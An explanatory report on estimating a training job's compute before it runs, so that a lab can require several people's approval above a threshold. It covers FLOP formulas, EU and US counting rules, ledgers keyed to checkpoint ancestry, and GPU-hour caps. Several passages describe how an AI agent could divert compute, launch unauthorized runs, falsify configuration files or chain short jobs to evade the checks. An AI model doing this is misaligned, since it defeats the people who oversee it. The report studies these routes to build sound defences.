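# Estimating a training job's total compute before it runs, for approval thresholds

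## What must a scheduler know before a large training job starts?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so the European Union and, for a time, the United States tied legal duties to training compute. An AI laboratory could similarly set an approval threshold for its own staff, an amount of compute above which a training job needs the consent of several people before it may run. A person or program would then have to estimate the job's compute before it starts.

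Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, list as one advantage of using compute as a measure that developers can estimate it before they train a model. They also think the exact counting method matters little, because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold every year. That is probably right for a regulator who wants to pick out a handful of very large models. The method matters more to a laboratory deciding on one particular job, because a difference of a few per cent near the threshold can determine whether the job starts at once or waits for signatures.

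### Clusters, schedulers and jobs

Large models train on a cluster, a group of computers joined by a fast network so they can work on one problem together. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips specialized for training calculations, which are usually GPUs (graphics processing units). Many teams share a cluster, and a program called the scheduler divides it among them. The scheduler accepts requests, assigns accelerators to them, queues requests that have to wait, and can stop a running program.

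Each request is a job. A training run is all the computation that produces one trained model, and it may take many jobs. A program that crashes or runs out of time can resume in a new job from a checkpoint, a saved state of the partly trained model.

The user submits the number and type of accelerators, the program to run and a time limit, after which the scheduler ends the job. The program will often read a configuration file with the size and design of the model and the amount of training data. The scheduler does not need that file to find room for the job, so unless the laboratory makes it part of the submission, the scheduler has no record of what the chips are for. A job that trains a new model can then look identical to one that tests an old model for a month, because both can request the same number of chips for the same number of hours.

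Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies keep a database of everything their chips do. One entry in their mock-up lists a research workload, the user who ran it, the chip type (NVIDIA's GB200), the model, the names of the training script and dataset, and the 96,000 GPU-hours used. A GPU-hour is one accelerator held by a job for one hour, whether busy or idle. A scheduler could ask for nearly all the same fields at submission, but it would have only the GPU-hours requested, since the job would not have run yet. Even the finished entry doesn't give the job's compute in FLOP. Calculating that would also require the GB200's maximum speed and the share of that speed the job achieved.

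### Why ask before the job starts

An approval rule is needed mainly because one person with access to the cluster could otherwise train a powerful model without anyone else in the laboratory knowing. An AI agent, a system that writes and runs code on its own, could do the same if it works with an employee's access rights.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second case. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop of 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and policy. One of its four recommendations is that developers build robust tools to detect internal agents that egregiously misuse compute, with unauthorized training runs as a leading example. The paper recommends having these tools in place by the time agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering. It defines that point as when giving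 up the agents would reduce the laboratory's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.

The recommendation responds to a scenario in which an agent diverts compute from ordinary experiments to something nobody asked for, such as finding ways around the systems that monitor it. Clymer and colleagues also mention rogue employees as a source of harm. They list compute limits on experiments as one possible tool but don't propose a figure in FLOP.

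*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern from a corporate governance perspective. It discusses models that a company uses only internally, where outsiders see little and some people or AI systems have privileged access. An AI system with hidden goals could gather resources there undetected, and so could a small group seeking power. Requiring consent from several people is an old remedy for the second danger, since no one can then start the run alone.

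There is some evidence that internal agents go off course. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured, after which OpenAI paused access to it. That is still far from an agent launching a large training run by itself. The case for an approval rule rests more on the size of the possible harm and how easy it is to ask for approval than on any record of such runs.

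Clymer and colleagues, however, ask for detection, not prior approval. Detection may come during a run or after it, and by then there may be a checkpoint that someone can copy. An approval rule acts earlier, before there is a model to steal or use. But it applies only to training, while their recommendation also covers large amounts of inference (running a model that is already trained). A threshold on training jobs will not stop an agent that uses a thousand chips to look for security holes, because the agent trains nothing.

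They also require the tools to hold up against AI systems that deliberately try to subvert them. An agent that submits a job also writes its configuration file, so if the compute estimate depends on that file, the agent can choose the estimate.

### What laboratories have published

No laboratory appears to have published a compute threshold for approving its own training jobs. Laboratories may keep such thresholds private, so the lack of published ones is little evidence of what they do.

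OpenAI made the closest public proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. Several senior people, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the documents, and each should be able to veto the run, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The proposal therefore specifies who would approve a run, but it applies only to "frontier" runs, a term a scheduler cannot evaluate. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they seem to exclude pre-training, the long first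 phase in which a model learns from a large body of text.

OpenAI's other rules depend on what a model can do or where it will be used. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI requires extra monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools once a model is at least as capable as Sol, one of its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published three months later, describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and from internal use to the public. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI evaluation organization METR, finds that company policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards are too weak for the risk, which also requires a judgement about the model.

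An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, promised evaluations at every doubling of "effective compute" during a training run. Effective compute is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The framework did not require anyone to approve continuing the run after each doubling.

Heim and Koessler agree that capability is a better guide to danger than compute. They call compute a crude proxy for danger and want compute thresholds used only as a first filter. But a capability rule requires a model to test, and none exists before a new model's first training job. At that point, compute is one of the few things about the model that anyone can quantify.

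### From chips and hours to operations

Compute is an amount, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. That distance is the car's speed multiplied by time, and the total for a fleet is multiplied again by the number of cars.

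Heim and Koessler calculate how much compute one chip performs in a week. An NVIDIA A100 has a top speed of 312 teraFLOP/s (312 trillion operations a second) for 16-bit numbers, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. They call the calculation simplified, and its main simplification is to assume that the chip runs at top speed all week. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, memory or one another. If the A100 did useful work at 40% of its top speed, it would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week.

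With that correction the compute of a job is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of accelerators, L the running time in seconds, H the peak rate of one accelerator in FLOP/s and U the utilization. The peak rate is the maximum that the maker states for the chip at a given number format. Utilization is the number of operations that the model's training requires, divided by the number that the chips could have performed at peak rate in the same time. Since that is how U is defined, the equation is an identity: it holds for every job once the job has ended. All the uncertainty at submission lies in what one puts into it.

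### An example job

Suppose a user submits a job to train a dense language model with 70 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are words or parts of words, and a dense model uses all its parameters to process each one. The job asks for 2,048 NVIDIA H100s and a time limit of 14 days. Suppose also that each H100 has a peak rate of 989 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers.

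The laboratory in this example has an approval threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Both the threshold and the job are invented. The threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a single A100 running at top speed would need about a century to reach it.

| Term | Value in the example | Status at submission |
|---|---|---|
| N, accelerators | 2,048 | Known: the scheduler hands them out |
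| L, running time | At most 1,209,600 seconds (14 days) | Bounded: the job may end sooner |
| H, peak rate | 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s | Known for a given chip and number format |
| U, utilization | Perhaps 0.40 | Guessed |

The scheduler knows N for certain because it controls the chips. It also sets the upper limit on L, because it will end the job after 14 days, but it cannot predict whether the program will crash on the second day or finish on the twelfth. H is slightly harder to determine than the table suggests because it depends on both the chip type, which is in the scheduler's inventory, and the number format, which the program chooses. An H100, for example, has a higher peak rate for 8-bit numbers than for 16-bit ones.

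U is the weak point of the estimate because nobody can read it off the request. The user may have a figure from an earlier job, and the laboratory may have averages for similar work, but U can be different for a new model on a new number of chips. A user who wants to avoid the approvers also has a reason to understate it.

Part of the answer needs no guess. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so the first three terms give a ceiling:

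2,048 × 1,209,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.45 × 10^24 FLOP

The job cannot exceed this ceiling as long as it keeps to 16-bit numbers. If the ceiling were under 10^24, the scheduler could let the job through without knowing anything about the model or the quality of the code. With 2,048 H100s, that would require a time limit of about 5.7 days or less. The example job asks for 14 days, which puts its ceiling at almost two and a half times the threshold, so whether it will cross the threshold depends on U.

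At 40% utilization, the full 14 days yield 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 2% below the threshold, so the job needs no approval. The break-even point is about 40.8%. A guess of 35% gives 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP and a guess of 45% gives 1.1 × 10^24, so two engineers with reasonable estimates could disagree about whether the same job needs approval. The result is nearly as sensitive to the time limit, since at 40% utilization seven more hours would take the job over the threshold.

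This arithmetic assumes that the job computes until the scheduler stops it. If the program instead ends after 2.3 trillion tokens, faster chips make it finish sooner but don't change the total compute. The model's size and the number of tokens would then be enough to calculate the total without U, provided that the scheduler has access to these numbers and there is reason to trust them.

A laboratory can deal with the unknown term in three ways:

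- A cap on GPU-hours leaves utilization out and sends a job to the approvers when its accelerators multiplied by its time limit exceed a fixed number (the example job asks for 688,128 GPU-hours).
- A configuration-based estimate calculates the operations from the model's size and design and the amount of training data, and so has no use for running time or chip speed.
- Metering lets the job start, measures its use of computation as it runs, and halts it at the threshold if nobody has approved more.

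## Which computation counts, and how are separate jobs added together?

The formula C = N × L × H × U gives the compute of a single job. Before comparing a total with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a laboratory also has to decide which calculations to count and which jobs to add together. Training a model takes a lot of work besides the main run, such as generating data with other models, training helper models that grade answers, and starting runs that engineers later abandon.

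Regulators, companies and researchers have published rules on which computation counts, because legal duties now depend on it. They have written much less about how to add separate jobs together, since regulators look at a model and its developer and have little reason to care how many jobs the developer submitted to a scheduler.

### Three sets of counting rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* gives the view of an association of large AI companies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is partly a reply to the Forum,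 and argues that the Forum's exclusions would let companies leave much of their development work out of the count.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities, but for models without systemic risk it counts only the compute that directly changes the parameters. Casper and colleagues want to count all compute used to develop a model, whether or not it affected the final version. The Frontier Model Forum offers no general rule, but it mostly excludes operations that add nothing to the finished model.

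| Computation | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | No rule | Counts, as part of making the dataset |
| Discarded branches | Probably does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Recomputed activations | Does not count | Does not count | Counts, under the general rule |
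| Training a distillation teacher | Does not count | No rule | Counts, unless the teacher is someone else's open model |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | No rule | Counts, under the general rule |
| Number formats | Every operation counts the same | Every operation counts the same | No rule |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer had to make 100 to find the 10. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data.

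Generating synthetic data can take enough compute to change whether a job needs approval. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. If the example job needed synthetic data in the same proportion, generating it would add 2.45 × 10^23 FLOP to the job's 9.8 × 10^23 (at 40% utilization), for a total of about 1.2 × 10^24. The job would then need approval only under a rule that counts synthetic data.

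A branch is a copy of a partly trained model that engineers train further in a different way, often to see which version turns out best. The Forum leaves out discarded branches because no information from them goes explicitly into the final model. The Commission has no rule that names branches, but it exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research. An abandoned branch seems to fit that description. However, the argument about the 100 samples supports counting abandoned branches, because a developer who keeps the best of ten had to train all ten to find it. Casper and colleagues apply this reasoning to branches, and call training several models and picking the strongest an integral part of development.

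Activations are intermediate results that training needs again to calculate how to adjust a network's parameters. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so programs often discard them and recalculate them later. The Commission and the Forum don't count this recomputation, because it saves memory without making the model more capable. Casper and colleagues list the exclusion among the Forum's loopholes. They would count every operation the hardware performs, even multiplications by zero that a model could in theory do without. Utilization, as defined for the formula above, covers only the operations that training requires, so a hardware-based estimate also excludes recomputation. An on-chip operation counter would include it and give a higher figure for the same job.

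Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and Casper and colleagues use it to show how misleading a narrow count can be. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, but that figure left out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had learned a good deal. Epoch AI gives an older and much smaller example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

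The Commission's rules exclude the teacher's training from the student's total. But if the teacher generates texts for the student to learn from, the compute used to generate them would fall under the rule on synthetic data. Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, are exempt in the same way as teachers. The Forum doesn't mention teachers or reward models. It would treat models that a developer trains together as one model, but would count models separately if they only work side by side, such as a chat model and a separate safety filter. A teacher that finished training earlier would presumably count separately.

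The Commission and the Forum both count an operation on two 8-bit numbers the same as one on two 16-bit numbers. The Forum's reason is that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. An H100 works roughly twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so switching the example job from 16-bit to 8-bit raises its ceiling from 2.45 × 10^24 FLOP to about 4.9 × 10^24, even though it uses the same chips for the same time. A scheduler that doesn't know the format has to assume the fastest one the chip supports.

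### The legal thresholds and when a developer must estimate

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. California's SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained general model that was trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

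New York's RAISE Act, in the amended text from the New York State Senate, uses the same threshold as California's law and nearly identical wording on which computation counts. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version also covered models that a developer had derived from a frontier model through distillation. For other models, it required a compute cost above $100 million as well as more than 10^26 operations. The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the distillation provision and the cost requirement. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

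Neither state's definition mentions synthetic data, discarded branches, teacher models or reward models. A developer near the 10^26 threshold therefore has to decide, for example, whether generating data is part of the "original training run". The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, which is sensible because the law leaves many of them open. Cooley points out that, under the current wording, a model can start below the threshold and cross it later through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

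All these legal totals are far beyond what the example's 2,048 H100s can reach in one job, so on a cluster of that size they are always sums over many jobs. At 40% utilization, the cluster needs about 143 days for 10^25 FLOP and nearly four years for 10^26.

The EU is also the only one of these jurisdictions with detailed rules on timing. According to a recital of the AI Act, developers can know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, because training takes considerable planning and they allocate the compute beforehand. The Commission concludes that they should estimate the model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. What they do next depends on the result:

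- If the estimate meets the 10^25 threshold, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.
- If it falls short, the developer should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during training and for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission once it knows that the total has met or will meet the threshold.

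The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, while the Forum allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

California's SB 53 doesn't separately require developers to estimate compute, but it counts compute they plan to use. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has started training a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider how well developers can tell before training begins whether the law will cover them.

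For an approval rule, the European procedure is a useful model of when to estimate compute, but a less useful one of what happens afterwards. It requires the developer only to notify, so training can go ahead without permission during the two weeks allowed for notification. The example job lasts exactly two weeks, so if a laboratory's own rule allowed the same delay, the approvers might not hear of the run until the day it finished.

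### Why an approval rule may need to count differently

A laboratory is free to define its own total. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet the legal definitions in California and the EU, and notes that the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. This is a precedent for keeping internal rules separate from legal ones, but not for counting compute differently.

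The legal rules assign a total to a model, usually one that somebody will sell or release, whereas an approval rule has to cover the decision to start a run. This difference matters for discarded branches. Suppose an employee trains the example model without telling anyone, tests it, and deletes it. Nothing from it enters the laboratory's next product, so under the Forum's rule, and probably the Commission's, it adds nothing to that product's total. Yet the run used 2,048 chips for two weeks at one person's request, which an approval rule is meant to prevent.

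Leaving out discarded branches is also hard in practice, because nobody knows at submission which branches will be discarded. A company that counts compute after training can exclude the failures because it knows which runs failed, but a scheduler would have to rely on the user's claim. The exemption for exploratory research has the same weakness, since any run can be called exploratory until its results turn out to be good. An approval rule should therefore count every training job in full when it starts, regardless of what happens to the model later.

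This is close to what Casper and colleagues propose, except for one exemption that doesn't suit a submission form. They exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, so that compute rules don't discourage it. They admit that such work is hard to separate from work that also adds capabilities, and ask developers for a justification that others can audit. An audit months later may be enough for a regulator, but on a submission form anyone could claim the exemption, including an AI agent. It would be better to leave that judgement to the approvers, who can clear a harmless job in a few minutes.

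Teachers and reward models need less attention here than in the legal rules. Training the teacher was itself a job that had to pass the same check when it started, so adding its compute to the student's would count the same run twice. The remaining danger is that a small student becomes nearly as capable as its teacher. If DistilBERT's 3% held for much larger models, which is doubtful, a student could learn from a 10^24 FLOP teacher with 3 × 10^22 FLOP of its own, or about ten hours on the example's chips. No reasonable compute threshold would stop a job that small, so a laboratory worried about this needs a rule on who may use the teacher's outputs for training.

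The hardest choice is whether a job that starts from an existing model's weights should count the compute that went into them. The Commission counts it, which makes sense for a law about finished models. But in a laboratory whose main model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, every job that fine-tuned it would then total at least fifty times the example's threshold, even an hour's work on eight chips. The approvers would get a stream of trivial requests and would probably start signing them without reading.

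Counting only new compute avoids this, but a small addition to a strong model can make it much more capable. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that had extra training in reasoning and more time to produce each answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but both that figure and the assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o are guesses. A rule that starts each fine-tuning job at zero would count such a step as a small job.

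One compromise is to record both the compute used to produce the starting weights and the compute that new jobs add, and to set the approval threshold for the added compute based on the starting compute. For instance, a new model might need approval at 10^24 FLOP, while further training of a model that already took more than 10^25 FLOP might need approval at 10^23 FLOP. A large round of reinforcement learning on the laboratory's best model would then need approval, but small fine-tuning jobs would not.

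### One training run, many jobs

Whichever computation a laboratory counts, it has to add it up across jobs. A new job can load a checkpoint and continue training from the next step, and how often this happens makes almost no difference to the finished model. A check that looks at each job separately restarts its count from zero whenever training resumes.

Checking each job separately can understate a run's compute even when nobody is trying to evade the threshold. Suppose the example job, whose ceiling was well above the threshold, crashes on the ninth day and the user submits a new job for the last five days. The new job's ceiling is 8.75 × 10^23 FLOP, so it passes whatever its utilization, even though it finishes the same model. Adding up requested time can overstate the compute instead. If the user leaves the new job's time limit at 14 days, the two requests total 28 days and have a combined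 ceiling of 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what the run needs.

A crash also wastes any training steps run after the last checkpoint. Those steps add nothing to the model, so a legal total would presumably exclude them. In the example, counting seven lost hours would be enough to take the run over the threshold. For approval, it is simpler to include lost steps, because the chips did perform that computation and finding out which steps survived would take more effort than a few per cent of the total would justify.

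Long runs may also have to be split into short jobs. If a cluster limits every job to a day so that other users get a turn, a large model can only be trained through a chain of jobs. Chaining jobs is also the easiest way to avoid a per-job threshold.

Take the example run and divide it into fourteen jobs of one day each, all on 2,048 H100s. The ceiling of each job is

2,048 × 86,400 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.75 × 10^23 FLOP

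or 17.5% of the threshold. At 40% utilization the job performs 7.0 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 7%. Every one of the fourteen would pass even a check that assumed perfect efficiency. Together they do exactly the work of the 14-day job, which would fail that check. A fifteenth day would take the true total to 1.05 × 10^24, and a user who kept going for a year would reach about 2.6 × 10^25, beyond the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. No single job would ever have come near the laboratory's limit.

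Adding the compute of separate jobs is easy. The Commission tells developers whose hardware changes during training to apply the formula to each period separately and sum the results, and jobs can serve as the periods. It also treats everything from the large pre-training run onwards as one model, including later development by the same company, so a developer can't restart the count by calling the next stage a new model. A company filling in a notification already knows which periods belong together, but a scheduler needs a way to identify which jobs do.

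### A ledger and what to sort it by

The remedy is a ledger, a running total of each account's compute that the scheduler checks before it accepts a job. When a user submits a job, the scheduler adds the job's ceiling to the account's total and compares the sum with the threshold. If the sum is low enough, the scheduler accepts the job and reserves the ceiling. When the job ends, the scheduler replaces the reservation with the compute the job actually used, if that was measured. This needs no new kind of software, because Slurm, a widely used scheduler, can already enforce budgets for groups of users.

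The reservation is necessary because users can submit many jobs at once. Without it, a user could submit all fourteen one-day jobs in the same minute, and each would pass because the account would still be empty. The table shows how the ledger handles the fourteen jobs, in units of 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Job | Total at submission, all jobs submitted together | Total at submission, each job submitted after the last has ended | True total after the job, at 40% utilization |
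|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8.75 | 4.55 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 10.50 | 5.25 | 4.20 |
| 12 | 21.00 | 9.45 | 8.40 |
| 13 | 22.75 | 10.15 | 9.10 |
| 14 | 24.50 | 10.85 | 9.80 |

If the user submits all the jobs together, the sixth needs approval. If the user waits for each job to finish, the ledger can replace its ceiling with a measurement, and at 40% utilization no job needs approval until the thirteenth. Both are false alarms at that utilization, since the run ends at 9.8, below the threshold of 10. At 45%, the true total would pass 10 during the thirteenth job, but the ledger would already have stopped the twelfth. Because the ledger counts each new job at its ceiling, the total can't pass the threshold between two checks, provided that the measurements are right, the ceiling uses the correct peak rate, and all the jobs are in the same account.

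That last condition is the difficult one because the scheduler needs a way to sort jobs. The obvious options are by project, by user or by the checkpoint from which a job starts. The database that Dean and Larsen propose would list the user and the model for each workload, so a laboratory that kept one would already have much of the data needed.

Adding up compute by project fits how laboratories already divide their clusters, but it combines a lot of unrelated work. A thousand small experiments of 10^21 FLOP each add up to 10^24 FLOP, even though none of them produced a large model. A team that keeps 2,048 H100s busy at 40% utilization will reach the threshold every 14.3 days, whatever it runs. The totals would therefore need regular resets, and a user could stay under the threshold by spreading a run across reset dates. Project totals also miss related work when someone assigns half of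 a run to another project, which is easy if users choose the project label themselves.

If compute is totaled per user, someone can answer for each total. But colleagues often hand large runs to one another, and if seven people each submit two of the fourteen jobs, each person's total is only 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization. Per-user totals also combine a busy engineer's unrelated experiments. An agent working with an employee's access rights adds its jobs to that employee's total, which may help the employee notice them, unless the agent can use several employees' accounts.

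Under checkpoint ancestry, a job's total is its own compute plus that of every earlier job whose weights it builds on. The fourteen jobs therefore form one line of descent, regardless of who submitted them or which project paid. This method is the closest to cumulative compute in the legal sense and the best defence against simple chains of jobs.

When a merged model's parents share an ancestor, the ledger must count the ancestor's compute only once. Suppose a base model takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, two branches take another 2 × 10^23 each, and an engineer averages the weights of the two branches into one model. Each branch has a total of 6 × 10^23, including the base model. Adding these totals gives 1.2 × 10^24, which is over the threshold but counts the base model twice. Adding each distinct job once gives the correct total, 8 × 10^23.

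Counting by ancestry also misses work that contributes no weights to the final model. If the engineer trains three branches of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP from the same base and keeps one, the surviving model has a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but the laboratory has spent 1.15 × 10^24. The count also omits the teacher's compute in distillation and synthetic data generation, because the student starts from its own weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs. Ancestry can also group too much together, since every fine-tuning job on the laboratory's main model inherits that model's compute unless the ledger records new and inherited compute separately.

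Separating the two opens a loophole that Casper and colleagues describe at the level of companies. They exempt the compute used to train models that a developer gets for free from the open web, but suggest that regulators still count it if the same developer released the model recently, for example in the last six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and continue training without counting the earlier compute. Inside a laboratory, a user could do the same by copying a checkpoint to the folder for outside models and starting the next job from there.

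The ledger should therefore use records from the storage system, which can log which job wrote each checkpoint and which jobs later read it, rather than depend on what users declare. Comparing file contents is a weaker test, because changing a single number makes two copies differ. Even the storage record fails if a program can send weights to another job over the network, or if researchers have storage that the system doesn't monitor.

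Since the keys fail in different cases, a laboratory could count each job toward more than one total and ask for approval when any total crosses its limit. The ancestry total would catch an ordinary chain of jobs, and a project total with a higher limit would catch discarded branches and runs whose origin somebody has hidden. In the example, a project limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP a quarter would let a team use 2,048 H100s for about 43 days at 40% utilization before the project total triggered a request for approval.

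## What does a cap on GPU-hours catch, and what does it miss?

The simplest check multiplies the number of accelerators a job requests by its time limit and compares the result with a fixed cap on GPU-hours. For the example job, the result is 688,128 GPU-hours. The job can't use more than that as long as the scheduler enforces both the accelerator count and the time limit.

The main advantage of a cap on GPU-hours is that it doesn't depend on what the program does. An agent can't evade it by writing a false model size into its configuration file, because the scheduler never reads that file. The cap also covers inference, which a threshold on training compute would miss. A thousand H100s held for two weeks use 336,000 GPU-hours, whether they are training a model or searching for security holes. The drawback is that the cap also flags long, harmless tests of old models.

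### Converting the threshold into GPU-hours

An H100 that runs at its 16-bit peak rate for an hour performs

989 × 10^12 × 3,600 ≈ 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP

At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 GPU-hours, and no 16-bit job on H100s can reach that total in fewer. At 40% utilization, an H100-hour yields 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP, so reaching the same threshold takes about 702,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory could set its cap at either figure, or at half the first if it allows faster 8-bit arithmetic.

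| Basis of the cap | GPU-hours | Longest job on 2,048 H100s | Example job | Error the cap accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak rate | 140,000 | 2.9 days | Needs approval | Stops 16-bit jobs that would perform only 2 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization |
| 16-bit peak rate | 281,000 | 5.7 days | Needs approval | Stops jobs that would perform only 4 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization |
| 16-bit at 40% utilization | 702,000 | 14.3 days | Passes | Lets through any job near the cap that runs more efficiently than 40% |

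The strict cap in the middle row tends to cause false alarms. It stops the example job, which would end just below the threshold at 40% utilization. The loose cap in the last row allows the job, which would cross the threshold without approval at 45% utilization.

The loose cap can be wrong by much more than that. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) report running a standard training benchmark, a model the size of GPT-3, at 815 teraFLOP/s per chip on 512 of the 800 H100s in a Japanese cluster. The organization behind the benchmark has not verified the result. They compare this rate with a peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, twice the chip's 16-bit peak, so they probably trained in 8-bit numbers. At 815 teraFLOP/s, a job that used the whole loose cap would perform 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than double the threshold, while one that used the whole strict cap would stay below it at 8.2 ×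 10^23.

### How many jobs would the strict cap stop?

False alarms are tolerable if they are few, and two published records of cluster use suggest that large jobs are rare. In *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, Hu and colleagues (2024) analysed six months of jobs on Seren and Kalos, two clusters that Shanghai AI Laboratory used to develop language models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters. Konishi and colleagues studied a single project on the SAKURAONE cluster that adapted two existing models of about 70 billion parameters to Japanese medicine.

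| | Seren | Kalos | SAKURAONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 2,288 A100s | 2,416 A100s | 800 H100s |
| Period | March to August 2023 | March to August 2023 | December 2024 to March 2025 |
| Which jobs count as large | Pre-training | Pre-training | 17 or more nodes (at least 136 chips) |
| Their share of jobs | 0.9% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Their share of GPU time | 69.5% | 94.0% | 73.3% |

The two studies define large jobs differently, one by purpose and the other by size, but in both, most of the other jobs were tiny. The median job on each Shanghai cluster ran for two minutes, and on Kalos, tests of partly trained models made up 92.9% of the jobs but took 0.8% of the GPU time. On SAKURAONE, 76.9% of jobs ran on a single node, a computer with eight GPUs, and took 1.8% of the GPU time.

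A cap equivalent to 10^24 FLOP would have stopped very few of the large jobs. At the A100's peak rate of 312 teraFLOP/s, the strict cap is 890,000 GPU-hours, so a job would have needed all of Kalos for more than 15 days to reach it. Hu and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of jobs on either cluster lasted longer than a day. On SAKURAONE, a job on 32 nodes would have needed about 46 days. These are actual running times, but a cap applies to the time a job requests, which can be much longer. People on SAKURAONE, for example, often planned for more training steps than they expected to need and cancelled the job once the model stopped improving.

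A lower threshold would have caught some of them. At 10^23 FLOP, the figure suggested above for further training of a strong model, the strict cap is about 28,000 H100-hours. A week on 32 SAKURAONE nodes uses 43,000 H100-hours. Konishi and colleagues report that 13.6% of the jobs on 17 to 32 nodes ran for more than a week. That works out to fewer than one in 200 of all jobs on the cluster, few enough for approvers to read each request properly.

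Neither record comes from a laboratory with a very large cluster. On 20,000 H100s, a job that uses every chip crosses the strict cap if its requested time exceeds 14 hours. A laboratory with a cluster that size would probably want a higher threshold, since otherwise its approvers would see most of its serious experiments.

The short running times also reveal a weakness of a cap on single jobs, which would count each restart from zero and could miss the largest training run on a cluster. Shanghai AI Laboratory trained models of over 100 billion parameters on these clusters in pieces, because the hardware kept failing. After a failure, developers restarted the run from its last checkpoint. Faults in NVLink, the connection between neighbouring GPUs, ended 54 jobs in the records. Those jobs had used 9,800 GPU-hours on average, about 1% of the A100 cap.

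### Setting the cap in Slurm

Slurm, the scheduler on both Seren and SAKURAONE, can already limit chips multiplied by time. Its MaxTRESMinsPerJob setting caps the resource-minutes one job may use. TRES stands for trackable resource, which is anything Slurm can count, such as processors, memory or GPUs. For the strict cap, an administrator would set the limit to about 16.9 million GPU-minutes, and the example job would request 41.3 million.

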